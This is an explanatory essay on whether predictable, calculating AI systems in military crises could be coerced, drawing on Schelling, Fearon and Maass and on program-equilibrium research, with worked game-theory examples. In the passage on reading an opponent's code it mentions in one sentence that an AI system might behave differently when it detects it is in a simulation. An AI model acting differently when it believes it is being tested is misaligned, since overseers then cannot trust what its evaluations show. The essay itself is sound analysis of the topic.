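# Are predictable, calculating AI decision-makers easier to coerce?

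## What is the argument that a calculating machine is easy to coerce?

Strategists study how one party gets its way by threatening another, and for most of the subject's history both parties were human. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence and help choose targets, and several writers have begun to ask how threats would work on a machine that weighed costs and benefits and felt nothing. Some expect such a machine to be easier to deter than a human leader, and therefore safer, while others think a rival could bully it.

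In *AI Arms and Influence* (2019), Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, illustrated the second possibility with a self-driving concept car built by Jaguar Land Rover. The car had cartoon-like eyes above its front bumper, which turned towards a pedestrian who was about to cross. It detected people with radar, and Payne explained that the eyes were there to make pedestrians less sure it would stop. Without them, a pedestrian could be fairly sure that the car had noticed her and would stop. On a road full of cars without eyes, people would walk into traffic at will, and the remaining human drivers would barge through, each "near certain" that the self-driving cars would back down. Payne did not test this, but researchers have studied how people treat driverless cars.

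The worry is that a rival state will treat a system that directs armed forces the way the pedestrian treats the car, and press its demands because it expects the system to back down.

### How threats work

Coercion means using threats to change what another party does, as when one government threatens to cut off another's gas supplies over a border dispute. One form is deterrence, which uses a threat to keep someone from acting. For example, a government might say, "If you land troops on our island, we will sink your ships." The other is compellence, which uses a threat to make someone act, stop acting or give something up. For example, the government might say, "Take your troops off our island, or we will sink your ships."

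Whether either threat works depends partly on its credibility, or how much others believe that the party making it will carry it out. An owner who did nothing about three earlier landings has little credibility. Success also depends on resolve, the losses or risk that a party will accept rather than give way. A government willing to lose a fleet to keep the island has more resolve than one willing to risk only a patrol boat. Every threat also implies an assurance, the promise that whoever complies will not suffer anyway. Invaders who agree to leave need to believe that nobody will sink their ships on the way home.

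Much of this vocabulary goes back to Thomas Schelling, the American economist who shaped Cold War thinking about nuclear bargaining. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling argued that a threat changes the victim's behaviour because he expects violence still to come. The victim must also see that this violence depends on what he does next.

### The optimistic view

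People are often bad at seeing this. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) summarises psychological work on how leaders overrate their control over events, imagine that the adversary is more disciplined and centralised than it is, and read ambiguous news as proof of what they already believed about the other side. An article on the defence website Wavell Room (2022) describes a case from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The captain and political officer of the Soviet submarine B-59 had lost track of the wider situation. They knew that they were in international waters and had not attacked first, and from this they may have concluded that they had met the conditions for using a nuclear weapon. Another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, faced the same American threat but seems to have grasped what would follow. The threat worked only on him, and many people credit him with preventing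 a war.

On the optimistic view, a machine free of panic, pride and wishful thinking should behave like Arkhipov every time. It would compare the threatened punishment with the prize and hold back when the punishment was larger. It would not fight on to justify losses already suffered. James Johnson made a version of this argument in an earlier article, *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020), where he allowed that AI tools might spare commanders from chasing sunk costs, misjudging risk and falling into groupthink. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that the literature on deterrence implies that restraint gets harder to encourage as each side knows less about the other's capabilities and resolve. A machine would therefore also benefit its rival if the rival could see how it made choices,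 because that would remove some of the rival's ignorance.

Johnson states this case without accepting it. His article concludes that automation would on balance make escalation more likely, partly because reading a threat correctly requires understanding the people who make it. He relies on a wargame that Wong, Yurchak, Button and colleagues ran at RAND, an American research institute, and published as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). They judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. This was a single exploratory game that predates today's language models, which can interpret diplomatic messages to some degree. Johnson's article also raises a difficulty that seems to me harder for better technology to remove, since it applies even to perfectly rational parties.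 They can still end up fighting when each hides how much it would endure, or when neither can commit itself to keeping a bargain.

### Three ways to exploit the machine

Critics can grant the optimists their machine and ask what a clever rival would do with it.

The rival could advance in steps that are each too small to be worth a fight, which strategists call salami tactics. Suppose the machine guards a stretch of sea and would rather lose a reef than start a war. It gives up the first reef. The same calculation applies to each reef after that, so the rival eventually takes the whole stretch. A proud commander might at some point fight harder for a reef than its value justified, and a rival who knew that would have a reason to stop early.

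Or the rival could commit first in a test of nerve. The standard model is Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other, each prefers that the other swerve, and both do worst if neither does. A commitment is a step that removes or penalizes one's own later options, so that a threat or refusal is believable. Schelling's famous example, which Payne retells, is to throw the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. The other driver now has to choose between swerving and crashing. If that driver always plays a best response, meaning the choice that gives a player most given what the other does, it swerves. In Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*| 

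The second chapter of the same book describes pedestrians using the same trick. People who walk against the lights on busy streets deter trucks by stepping in front of them, although a collision would hurt the walker far more than the driver. Payne's car is like the truck, except that there is no chance that the driver is drunk, distracted or in a bad mood.

The last part of the argument is that a calculating machine cannot make believable threats of ruin in return. According to the madman theory, which Payne traces to Richard Nixon, a leader who seems irrational can make threats that would not be believed from a sane leader, because nobody is sure that he would shrink from mutual ruin. The same threat from a machine with a reputation for calculating coolly would look like a bluff. This makes the other two tactics safer to try, since a rival taking reefs or discarding steering wheels has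 less reason to fear an occasional mad reply.

No single work appears to set out all three parts together. The argument is an assembly of Cold War ideas about salami tactics, commitment and feigned madness, which later writers on AI have applied to machines piece by piece. Payne comes closest. His essay has the car that gives way, the madman and the missing steering wheel, but he does not discuss small steps, and he does not conclude that military machines would be pushovers. (He has since moved from thought experiments to simulation, with a 2026 tournament of crises between language models.)

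### Machines without fear

Payne's military example suggests that a calculating machine may not be easy to coerce. He imagines a "Universal Schelling Machine" that can escalate a confrontation by itself. The car will protect a pedestrian whatever happens, but this machine is meant to get what its owner wants, and if you step in front of it, "it might just run you down". If two of these machines faced each other, he could not say when either would accept defeat, because neither feels fear as people do.

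A third view is that nobody can intimidate a machine at all. The article in Wavell Room provides the premise that deterrence rests largely on emotion, in the form of fear of the consequences and of what may come next. If that is right, the optimists and their critics are both mistaken, since both assume that threats have some effect.

Schelling's account allows for coercion without fear. The target has to expect a loss and see how to avoid it, and a machine can do both. A chess program moves its queen out of danger without feeling anything. The machine does need a goal that the punishment would damage. Fear probably adds something in people, and Johnson notes that frightened people generally take fewer risks than enraged ones, so a threat that works mainly by terror may lose some of its force against a machine, though not all of it.

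Payne's two machines, both of which calculate, also expose a weakness in the analogy with the car. The car gives way because its makers ranked the pedestrian's safety above everything else, so in strategic terms it has almost no resolve. An equally calculating machine whose makers had set a high value on the reef would not give it up at the first challenge.

### Calculating, dispassionate, transparent

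The argument conflates three properties that don't always occur together. A decision-maker is calculating if it picks the option with the best expected result for its goals. It is dispassionate if fear, anger and pride play no part in the choice. It is transparent if an adversary can read, copy or infer the rule it uses to choose. Game theorists linked calculation to machines well before the current debate. Ken Binmore, whom Amadae quotes, thought it "natural to model a rational player as a suitably programmed computing machine".

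A doomsday device shows why the distinction matters. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure that it could retaliate after a nuclear strike. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, reports that experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. On most accounts, if it detected an attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to transmit the order. A fully automatic version that its owner had announced to the world would be dispassionate and transparent, but a rival could not exploit either property because the device would not be weighing anything. Payne says nobody can compel or deter such automatic systems. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue that automated nuclear threats may be more believable because a leader who automates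 them gives up the ability to back down, so automation can be a way to commit before a rival does.

Salami tactics depend mostly on the machine calculating short-sightedly. The rival needs it to weigh each slice alone, because if it counted the whole series, it might fight for the first reef. The machine's lack of anger also helps the rival, since people often resist small losses out of outrage. Transparency helps the rival find the largest slice the machine will let pass, but a patient rival could find that by trial, starting very small.

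Committing first in Chicken works only if the machine is both calculating and transparent. A driver who throws away his steering wheel is betting his life that he has correctly predicted how the machine will choose. The machine also has to detect that the wheel is gone and treat the commitment as real. If it fails at either, both cars crash.

The madman's advantage disappears only if rivals believe the machine is dispassionate, so its reputation matters more than how it actually works. Rivals who think the machine can't get angry may still think it unreliable. Payne calls modern AI a "black box" and expects doubt about how it works to make everyone more careful. That is hard to reconcile with a rival being sure that the machine will back down.

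### Military AI in 2026

Armed forces have not handed crises over to machines of this kind. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, describes how American and Israeli forces in the 2026 war with Iran used AI to track hundreds of thousands of moving parts and sort targets for thousands of strikes, while Iran used it to help find tankers and helicopters. On nuclear weapons, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, saw no evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems or formal launch decisions, but he thought indirect influence through neighbouring systems all but certain. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024, without binding either country, that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. Britain and France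 have made similar statements. Governments have been less willing to accept an international demand for human control. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. The United Nations recorded 118 votes for it, 9 against and 44 abstentions, and the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that no nuclear-weapon state voted in favour. A vote against the text is weak evidence that a state wants to automate, since the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects the American vote with a wider hostility to global rules on AI. A rival in a nuclear crisis would thus still face a human leader, though perhaps one who has a machine's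 analysis. Singer doubts that any leader would follow such advice against his own judgment, while Shanahan worries that the leader may not know a machine helped to write it.

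## Can an adversary take everything from such a machine in small steps?

The case that a calculating machine could lose its territory bit by bit rests on theory and on what governments have done to each other. The theory starts with an example from Schelling's *Arms and Influence*. A child told to stay out of the water sits on the bank with his bare feet in it. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water. He starts to wade, and since he wanders back and forth, he can claim that the depth averages out. Soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight, although no step was much worse than the one they had just allowed.

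Schelling thought that nearly all commitments had gaps like this. A government that swears to defend a border will not start a war because a few drunken soldiers wander across it. Its promise doesn't apply below some level of provocation, and an adversary can look for that level by probing. It stops a convoy or flies a plane over the border, and calls this an accident if anyone objects. If nobody does, it goes further the next time. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes, describes a hypothetical Soviet takeover of West Berlin by this method. A Soviet division arrives to calm some border clashes, the road to the city closes, and East Germany offers to supply the inhabitants. At each stage Western governments have to decide whether this is the invasion they promised to resist, and they lose the city before they have an answer.

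Announcing an exact threshold closes the gap but also shows a rival how far it can go without triggering a response. If a government promises to fight when more than a hundred soldiers land on its island, its rival learns that it can safely land up to a hundred. An article in War on the Rocks describes repeated probes against the alliance that protects South Korea, each calibrated to stay under the allies' red lines. Dan Altman, a political scientist who studies how states seize land, warned in slides published by the research company NSI (2018) that a clear declared policy was "no panacea".

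Vague limits can be exploited too. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous stretch of border or an island between two countries. A machine with a precise rule would at least leave fewer of these. But a vague threshold also puts the prober at risk of misjudging the limit, which a transparent machine would let them look up. Schelling thought that the Soviet Union had misjudged how much the United States would tolerate in Cuba, and that the Korean War might have started as an incident that its planners hoped was too small to provoke an American response.

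### A territory of twenty slices

An invented example shows how much such a machine might lose. It guards a territory of 20 slices, each worth 5 to it. The attacker tries to take one slice at a time and may stop at any time. The machine either gives up each slice or fights. A fight lowers each side's payoff by 32 and ends the contest permanently, and the machine keeps everything it held when the fight began, including the disputed slice. Both sides know all this.

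If the machine judges each slice alone, it compares 5 with 32 and gives up the slice. After 20 such comparisons, it has lost 100 to avoid losing 32.

If the machine looks ahead, the contest can be solved by backward induction, working out the last decision first and using the answer to settle the one before. With one slice left, the machine loses 5 by conceding and 32 by fighting, so it concedes. With two left, conceding means losing both, but that loss of 10 is still smaller than the loss from fighting. The loss from conceding grows by 5 with each extra slice. At seven slices it reaches 35, so the machine fights. The attacker therefore leaves a machine with seven slices alone, because it would lose 32 and gain nothing.

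That changes the machine's decision when eight slices are left. If it gives up one, the attacker will stop at seven, so the machine loses 5 in total. The total loss from giving in then rises by 5 with each additional slice and reaches 35 again at 14.

| Slices the machine holds | Total loss if it concedes | Loss if it fights | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 32 | Concedes |
| 6 | 30 | 32 | Concedes |
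| 7 | 35 | 32 | Fights |
| 8 | 5 | 32 | Concedes |
| 13 | 30 | 32 | Concedes |
| 14 | 35 | 32 | Fights |
| 15 | 5 | 32 | Concedes |
| 20 | 30 | 32 | Concedes |

The machine starts with 20 slices and gives up six, worth 30, before the attacker stops. Because it looks ahead, it keeps the other 14, worth 70. In this game, a machine that looks ahead can never lose more than it would by fighting once, because it could always have fought for the first slice. It still loses land within that limit, and the attacker, who can make the same calculations, takes six slices without risk.

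The exact stopping points are very sensitive to the cost of a fight. If a fight cost the machine 29, it would fight with 18 slices left, and an attacker who believed the cost was 32 would accidentally start a war while trying to reduce the territory to 14. If a fight cost 99, the machine would fight for the first slice, because the whole territory is worth 100, even though war would be three times as costly. These results are too fragile to plan a defence around, but they show how much the attacker's safety depends on knowing the machine's costs precisely.

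### When each gain makes the next one easier

The example leaves out one good reason to worry about small losses, that they can weaken the loser in later fights. Its machine fights equally well with one slice or twenty, but in a real dispute the adversary may soon build a runway on the reef it took. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled territory that is also a source of military strength. Two states share a territory over an endless series of periods. In each period one of them sets a new division, by seizing land or handing some over, and the other accepts it or goes to war. War harms both sides, the winner takes everything, and each side's chance of winning depends on how much it held before the latest change. Both states know the whole game and look ahead without limit. Fearon had governments in mind, but the states in his model never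 act out of confusion or anger, so his results should hold for a calculating machine too.

In the simplest version a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land. The defender then loses all of it, and war never breaks out. In every period the attacker takes a slice of size

c(1 − δ)²

where c is the defender's cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the defender values the next period compared with this one. The formula balances two quantities. Losing a slice for good costs the defender its size divided by (1 − δ), which is the value of holding it now and in every later period. Giving way also puts off the war for one period, and that saves c(1 − δ). The attacker takes just enough to make the two equal, so the defender never quite has a reason to fight.

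Suppose the defender starts with half the land, a war would cost it as much as the whole territory yields in a year, and it values next year's yield at 0.9 of this year's. The attacker takes 1% of the territory each year and has all of it after 50 years. If the defender values next year's yield at 0.95 of this year's, the attacker takes only 0.25% a year and needs 200 years. A more patient defender lasts longer but still loses everything in this version of the model.

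The machine follows its settings correctly throughout. Judged from the first year, losing everything slowly is about as bad for it as fighting one war, because most of the losses lie far in the future and it gives those little weight. The 20-slice example had the same limit on losses judged this way, but here the machine can lose the entire territory without exceeding it. An owner who cared what became of the land in 50 years would be appalled. Somebody has to choose how heavily a machine discounts the future, and in this model that choice determines how fast it loses the land.

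Whether the defender loses everything depends on how much military strength each piece of land adds. Fearon found that when a little land shifts the military odds a great deal (offence dominance), the larger state eliminates the smaller or comes close to it. This can happen even if the smaller state sets the division, since it has to keep giving up land to avoid war. When land shifts the odds only slightly (defence dominance), the defender's chances in a war fall more slowly than its holdings. As it loses land, war therefore becomes more attractive compared with keeping what it has left, and the division stabilises. With the numbers above and odds half as sensitive to territory, the attacker's share would level off at 70%.

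The attacker also has to be able to make its demands small enough. An island may be impossible to take in parts, and crossing a river may change the military odds all at once. Fearon showed that a patient defender may prefer war to making even the smallest concession available. The attacker then has to choose between the status quo and war. The underlying problem is that the attacker can't credibly promise to stop once it is stronger. Powell (2006) later argued that the same mechanism operates in preventive wars, and cited Czechoslovakia's fate in the Munich crisis as an example of bargaining over something that affects later bargaining power.

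### What states have taken from each other

Governments seize land in small pieces much more often than they extract it by threats. Altman collected data on every land grab by fait accompli since 1918. In these cases, a state took territory without a prior threat and left the victim to accept the loss or escalate. The published article, covered in The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?*, counts 112 of them up to 2016. Since the First World War, states have been roughly nine times more likely to gain territory this way than by coercive threat, which would put gains by threat at about a dozen. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), an announcement of his book *Taking Territory*, large conquests have become rarer since 1945 while small, targeted seizures have continued. The bookseller Sanctum Books describes the book's data as 175 attempted conquests between 1918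 and 2024.

These counts are good evidence that a limited grab often succeeds. They are weaker evidence about salami tactics, which require repeated grabs, because a list of separate seizures does not show how many belonged to a series. War on the Rocks points out that a fait accompli can also be a single large move, such as Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956.

Real attackers also don't always calculate as neatly as those in the models. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the value of the land cannot explain most of the small seizures since 1945, and that these seizures often stem from the career incentives of military officers, who gain from being seen to take territory. An officer seeking promotion might therefore continue past 14 slices.

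The repeated version is the subject of Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, which combines a formal model with two historical cases. In the model a state seizes something and its rival decides whether to retaliate. The rival gives way when

r > v(i + x)

Here r is the loss from retaliating, v the chance that retaliation reverses the seizure, i the influence lost to the seizure, and x any further losses the rival expects if it lets this one pass. The 20-slice machine follows the same rule with v equal to 1. When it judges a slice alone, it sets x at zero and gives way, because the slice is worth 5 and retaliating would lose it 32. When it looks ahead with seven slices left, it sets x at 30 and retaliates, because the total at stake is now 35. If retaliation had only an even chance of recovering the slice, the machine would retaliate only when more than 64 was at stake.

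Maass derives five conditions that make salami tactics attractive. The victim would lose a lot by retaliating, and retaliation would be unlikely to undo the seizure. The attacker loses little by making the seizure. The attacker expects much more to follow, but the victim does not.

His older case is the American acquisition of Florida from Spain. In September 1810 local rebels, encouraged by an American agent, seized the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge, and President James Madison annexed the district a month later. Mobile surrendered without a fight in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson took every remaining Spanish fort in Florida except St Augustine, supposedly against orders, and Spain agreed to cede the territory the following year. Spanish leaders saw what was happening and called American conduct "Machiavellian". But rebellions were breaking up their empire in Latin America, and a war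 with the United States might have destroyed what was left of it.

The modern case is Russia's expansion into Georgia and Ukraine. Russian troops occupied the Georgian regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia in 2008 and later became notorious locally for moving border fences forward at night. Each move took only a few metres of pasture, which is not worth a war with a nuclear power. In 2014, soldiers in unmarked uniforms seized Crimea while Vladimir Putin called them local self-defence groups. Maass sees a similar method in the South China Sea, where Chinese patrols and construction have changed day-to-day control around the Spratly Islands.

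Maass chose both of his main cases because they fit the model, so they illustrate how salami tactics work but cannot establish how often they succeed. He says later studies might look at cases where states did not use these tactics. His article also predates February 2022, when Russia abandoned small steps in Ukraine and invaded outright.

### Could a better machine hold its ground?

Schelling's parents lost the argument partly because they got used to each new depth. A machine could record where the child stood on the first morning and measure every later step from there. But a calculating machine would not weigh past losses as such when deciding what to do next. If it has lost five slices and holds 15, it faces exactly the same choice as a machine that started with 15. Optimists like the fact that machines would ignore sunk costs, but here that means ignoring the five slices already lost.

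The record helps show what the attacker wants. When China extended its air defence zone over the East China Sea in 2013, Good Authority's *'Salami tactics' in the East China Sea* (2013) reported that some people saw a minor gesture to nationalists at home, while others saw another step in a bid for regional dominance. A machine that had logged every earlier incident might settle that question sooner and raise its estimate of x. It would still have to see through the excuses that attackers use to keep x low. Maass explains that they may say a patrol strayed by mistake or that private citizens did the seizing.

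Human leaders may be harder to coerce in small steps than the machine, because of two biases. Maass lists several reasons why they tend to overestimate a rival's ambitions, including the strain of a crisis and the habit of attributing an adversary's unwelcome acts to hostility. They also keep comparing their position with what they used to have, so they resent a new border for longer than a cool calculation would justify. By Maass's rule, a machine with accurate forecasts and no attachment to the old border would give way more readily than a suspicious human in the same position.

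The owner could instead order the machine to fight for the third slice regardless of its calculations. Without that order, a machine with 18 slices left would rather give up four more and lose 20 than fight and lose 32. An attacker who believed the order would take two slices and stop, so the owner would lose 10 instead of 30. The order works by taking the decision away from the calculating machine, and it carries the dangers of any automatic retaliation.

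A less drastic response is to answer each step in proportion. Suppose the machine loses 3 by undoing a seizure, perhaps by pulling up a fence the morning after it appears. Because 3 is less than 5, it does this every time and the attacker gains nothing. In 1945 Harry Truman did something similar to an ally. French forces had occupied part of northern Italy, hoping to annex it as a "minor frontier adjustment", and had announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. Schelling recounts that Truman stopped issuing supplies to the French army, which depended on them, until it left.

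Replies that only punish, without recovering the land, are less reliable from a calculating machine. Once the twentieth and last slice is gone, the machine has nothing left to protect, so it would not use resources to punish the theft. The attacker can therefore take that slice freely. Punishing the theft of the nineteenth would not save the twentieth, so the machine would not do that either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier slice. The threat of punishment can survive if the contest has no known end, or if the machine cannot choose to skip the punishment.

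Real governments do punish, with mixed results. The United States and the European Union imposed sanctions on Russia over Ukraine in 2014. The Russian prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, estimated that they had cost the country more than $100 billion by the end of 2015, but Russia kept Crimea. Maass thinks Putin probably expected sanctions but underestimated the economic damage because he did not foresee a fall in oil prices. On this account, Putin went ahead because he valued Crimea more than the harm he expected and because nobody was likely to reverse the annexation.

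For this reason, Maass advises defenders to put more effort into making seizures difficult, by fortifying important points and spotting trouble early. In his slides, Altman favours tripwires, which are small forces placed where an attacker would have to fight them, but he warns that deploying them can itself be a provocation. Machines seem well suited to early warning, since software can compare satellite images of a site from one day to the next. But Maass notes that Russia's seizure of Crimea caught its adversaries off guard in an age of real-time satellite surveillance.

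The best defence of the machine is that people do no better. The governments that lost land in Altman's data were all run by people. After the invasion of Georgia in 2008, the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, said that the United States had spent 45 years avoiding a military confrontation with Russia and that he saw no reason to change. "We don't need a war," Barack Obama said after the annexation of Crimea. Maass does not think either reaction shows weak leadership, since risking a major war over a peripheral interest would have been irrational. Treisman (2004) shows that even a highly resolved state may do well to concede, because fighting one challenger uses up the resources it needs to deter the next. If observers know that resolved states do this, they have no reason to read a concession as weakness.

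Human leaders also give way to small steps, then, but an attacker can know more in advance about how a machine will respond. Putin could be fairly confident in 2014 that Obama would not fight for Crimea, but he had to guess how much sanctions would hurt the Russian economy and seems to have underestimated it. A rival who could read the machine's rule and the losses it weighs would know before moving that it could take six slices without penalty and that taking the seventh would start a war.

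## Who wins a game of chicken against a player known to calculate?

A rival too impatient to take territory in slices could instead try to force the machine into a single choice between giving way and disaster. This is a game of Chicken, and an example with invented numbers shows why a calculating player might lose it.

Suppose a human driver and a calculating machine are speeding towards each other. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. If only one swerves, that player loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 10. The table lists the driver's payoff first.

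| | Machine swerves | Machine goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each player does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. The two outcomes in which one goes straight and the other swerves are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player would gain by changing its choice alone. Each player prefers the one in which the other swerves, and nothing in the table favours either equilibrium.

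In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random. Let p be the probability that the driver goes straight. A machine that swerves expects −p, because it loses 1 whenever the driver goes straight. A machine that goes straight gains 1 if the driver swerves and loses 10 if he doesn't, so it expects

(1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p

The machine does equally well with either choice when −p = 1 − 11p, which gives p = 0.1. The same calculation applies to the driver, so each player goes straight 10% of the time, they crash 1% of the time, and each averages −0.1. This is the only equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, so it is a reasonable benchmark for two strangers who cannot communicate.

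Suppose the driver throws his steering wheel out of the window, as in Schelling's example, and the machine sees him do it. The machine loses 1 if it swerves and 10 if it goes straight, so it swerves, and the driver gains 1. Better software would not help the machine, because it would only reach the same answer sooner.

The machine does better by swerving whenever the driver is more than 10% likely to go straight, so it may swerve without being sure that the steering wheel is gone. If a crash meant losing 1,000 points instead of 10, it would swerve at anything above 0.1%. A machine guarding against nuclear war might therefore give way on very weak evidence that its opponent won't back down.

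The driver's own risk grows in the same way. Before he throws out the wheel, he needs to be at least 90% sure that the machine will swerve, or 99.9% sure if a crash has a payoff of −1,000. Few human opponents are that predictable, but a machine with a reputation for calculating might be. Experiments described later test whether people take advantage of this when they play Chicken with machines.

### What the driver needs

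The driver has to commit before the machine does. If the machine has already locked its steering, or locks it at the same moment, throwing out the wheel guarantees a crash.

He also has to be unable to change his mind. If he keeps a spare wheel under the seat and the machine has that information, the two are back in the original game. Political leaders can usually back out of a commitment. A president who vows never to withdraw, for example, can still withdraw and put up with the embarrassment. With the payoffs above, a vow binds the driver only if breaking it would bring an additional loss of more than 9, because he loses 1 by swerving and 10 in a crash.

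Throwing out the steering wheel helps the driver only if the machine sees him do it. Suppose the machine misses it and keeps choosing at random, going straight 10% of the time. The committed driver then averages −0.1, the same as if he had kept the wheel. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but plans to wait a few days before announcing it, and the American attack comes first.

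If the machine sees the driver's wheel imperfectly, the driver may be almost as badly off as if it couldn't see the wheel at all. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second player observes removes the advantage of moving first. Suppose the machine's camera is wrong 1% of the time, and both players firmly expect the driver to keep his wheel and swerve. If the camera then reports that the wheel is gone, the machine concludes that the camera is wrong, because it was certain the driver would keep the wheel, and goes straight. The driver can foresee this, so he keeps the wheel and swerves. If the camera were perfect, the machine would have to believe the report, and the driver would win by throwing out the wheel. With a slightly unreliable camera, throwing out the wheel no longer determines who swerves, and it could be either player.

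This is less of a defence than it sounds, because it relies on the machine being certain beforehand. Let x be the probability it gave, before looking, to the driver throwing out his wheel. After the camera's report it should swerve if

0.99x / (0.99x + 0.01(1 − x)) > 0.1

That is true for any x above about 1 in 890, so a machine that had ever considered the possibility would probably trust its camera.

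Later research also weakened Bagwell's result. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that it holds only if players never randomize. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, with some randomizing, in which the first mover does almost as well as under perfect observation. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000) describes an experiment with four versions of a similar game, each with a different signal quality. Experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, studied contests in which the second mover can pay for a clearer signal, and found an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of committing. An AI that observes its opponent's moves imperfectly therefore can't count on that to protect it from an opponent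 who commits first.

### The machine can throw out its wheel too

So far the driver has moved first, but the machine's owner may be better able to. A leader's intentions are in his head, and his rivals have to guess them from speeches and troop movements. An owner could install a program that goes straight whatever happens and invite the rival to read it. Like a doomsday device, the program would calculate nothing during the crisis. The rival would then have to choose between swerving for −1 and crashing for −10.

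*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. The simulator learns exactly what the other will do and then plays a best response. In the first case considered, the simulator earns a small subsidy for simulating and so always does it. This gives the simulated player the advantage of moving first, which in Chicken removes the equilibrium in which the simulator wins. If a driver always reads a machine's program before deciding, the machine's owner will choose a program that goes straight, and the driver will swerve.

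The ability to read an opponent can thus be a handicap. In another small game from the same paper, a reader who can simulate the opponent chooses up or down, and the opponent chooses left or right. Without simulation, the opponent does better with left whatever the reader does, so the reader chooses down and gets 2 while the opponent gets 1. If the reader is certain to simulate the opponent before choosing, the opponent switches to right. The reader's best response is then up, which gives the reader 1 and the opponent 2.

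The machine's commitment only deters a rival who reads the machine, and a driver who is already confident that it will swerve has no reason to accept even a small penalty for reading it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that any equilibrium in which neither player randomizes survives when reading carries a payoff penalty, including the one where the driver wins. The benchmark equilibrium, in which the machine goes straight 10% of the time, is more fragile. By reading the machine, the driver could go straight whenever it was about to swerve and swerve whenever it wasn't. This would raise his average payoff from −0.1 to 0.8, so he would accept a penalty of up to 0.9 to do it. A visible commitment therefore protects the machine less against a driver who is confident it will swerve than against one who is unsure.

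These results assume that reading a machine's program reveals its exact move. If the machine has a private source of randomness, reading could reveal only its odds. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies this case, mainly through the example of a woman deciding whether to lend money to a robot that might steal it. The robot's owner starts with a program that never steals, then notices that she would still lend if it stole occasionally. He can lower its honesty to about 83% before lending stops being worthwhile to her. At that rate she no longer recovers the cost of reading the program, and she ends up refusing to lend, as she would if she could not read it.

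In Chicken, revealing only the odds could make a commitment safer. Suppose the machine's owner shows the driver a program that goes straight 11% of the time. The driver expects −0.11 if he swerves and −0.21 if he goes straight, so he swerves. The machine then averages 0.11, compared with 1 for a program that always goes straight. But if the driver goes straight without having looked at the program, they crash 11% of the time instead of every time.

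A real owner would also have to prove that the program he showed was the one in use. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other party might hand over fake source code or change the code after sharing it, and that an AI system might behave differently when it can tell that it is in a simulation. Armed forces keep their software secret for good reasons, including that an enemy could look for faults in it. An owner who can install an update overnight has a spare steering wheel, and so does a government that insists on a human veto. Software makes commitment faster, but that doesn't make rivals believe it. (Survey experiments on automated nuclear threats, discussed in a later section, test whether people do.)

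### Programs that read each other

If both sides delegate to software, each program can base its choice on the other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz gave this idea its modern form in 2004, under the name program equilibrium. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, define a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player could do better by replacing only its own.

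A simple program for Chicken would swerve if the other program was identical to it, and otherwise go straight. When two copies meet, both swerve and each gets 0. An owner who replaced his copy with anything else would face a program that goes straight, so he could get at most −1 and has no reason to replace it. This makes the outcome where both swerve stable, unlike in ordinary Chicken, where either player could gain by going straight. Both players also do better than the benchmark of −0.1.

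Checking for an identical copy is fragile, because one renamed variable would make the two players crash into each other. Theorists have designed programs that look for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, so that two programs can still cooperate when they are written differently. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) says that program equilibrium faces significant practical hurdles, and proposes using language models to interpret the other side's code instead of requiring a proof.

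Language models can sometimes predict what a program will do by reading its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to cheat a partner, and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84% of the time when they scrambled every label in the code. Models did worse on programs that made random choices. These programs were short scripts, and a later section discusses the different problem of predicting a large neural network.

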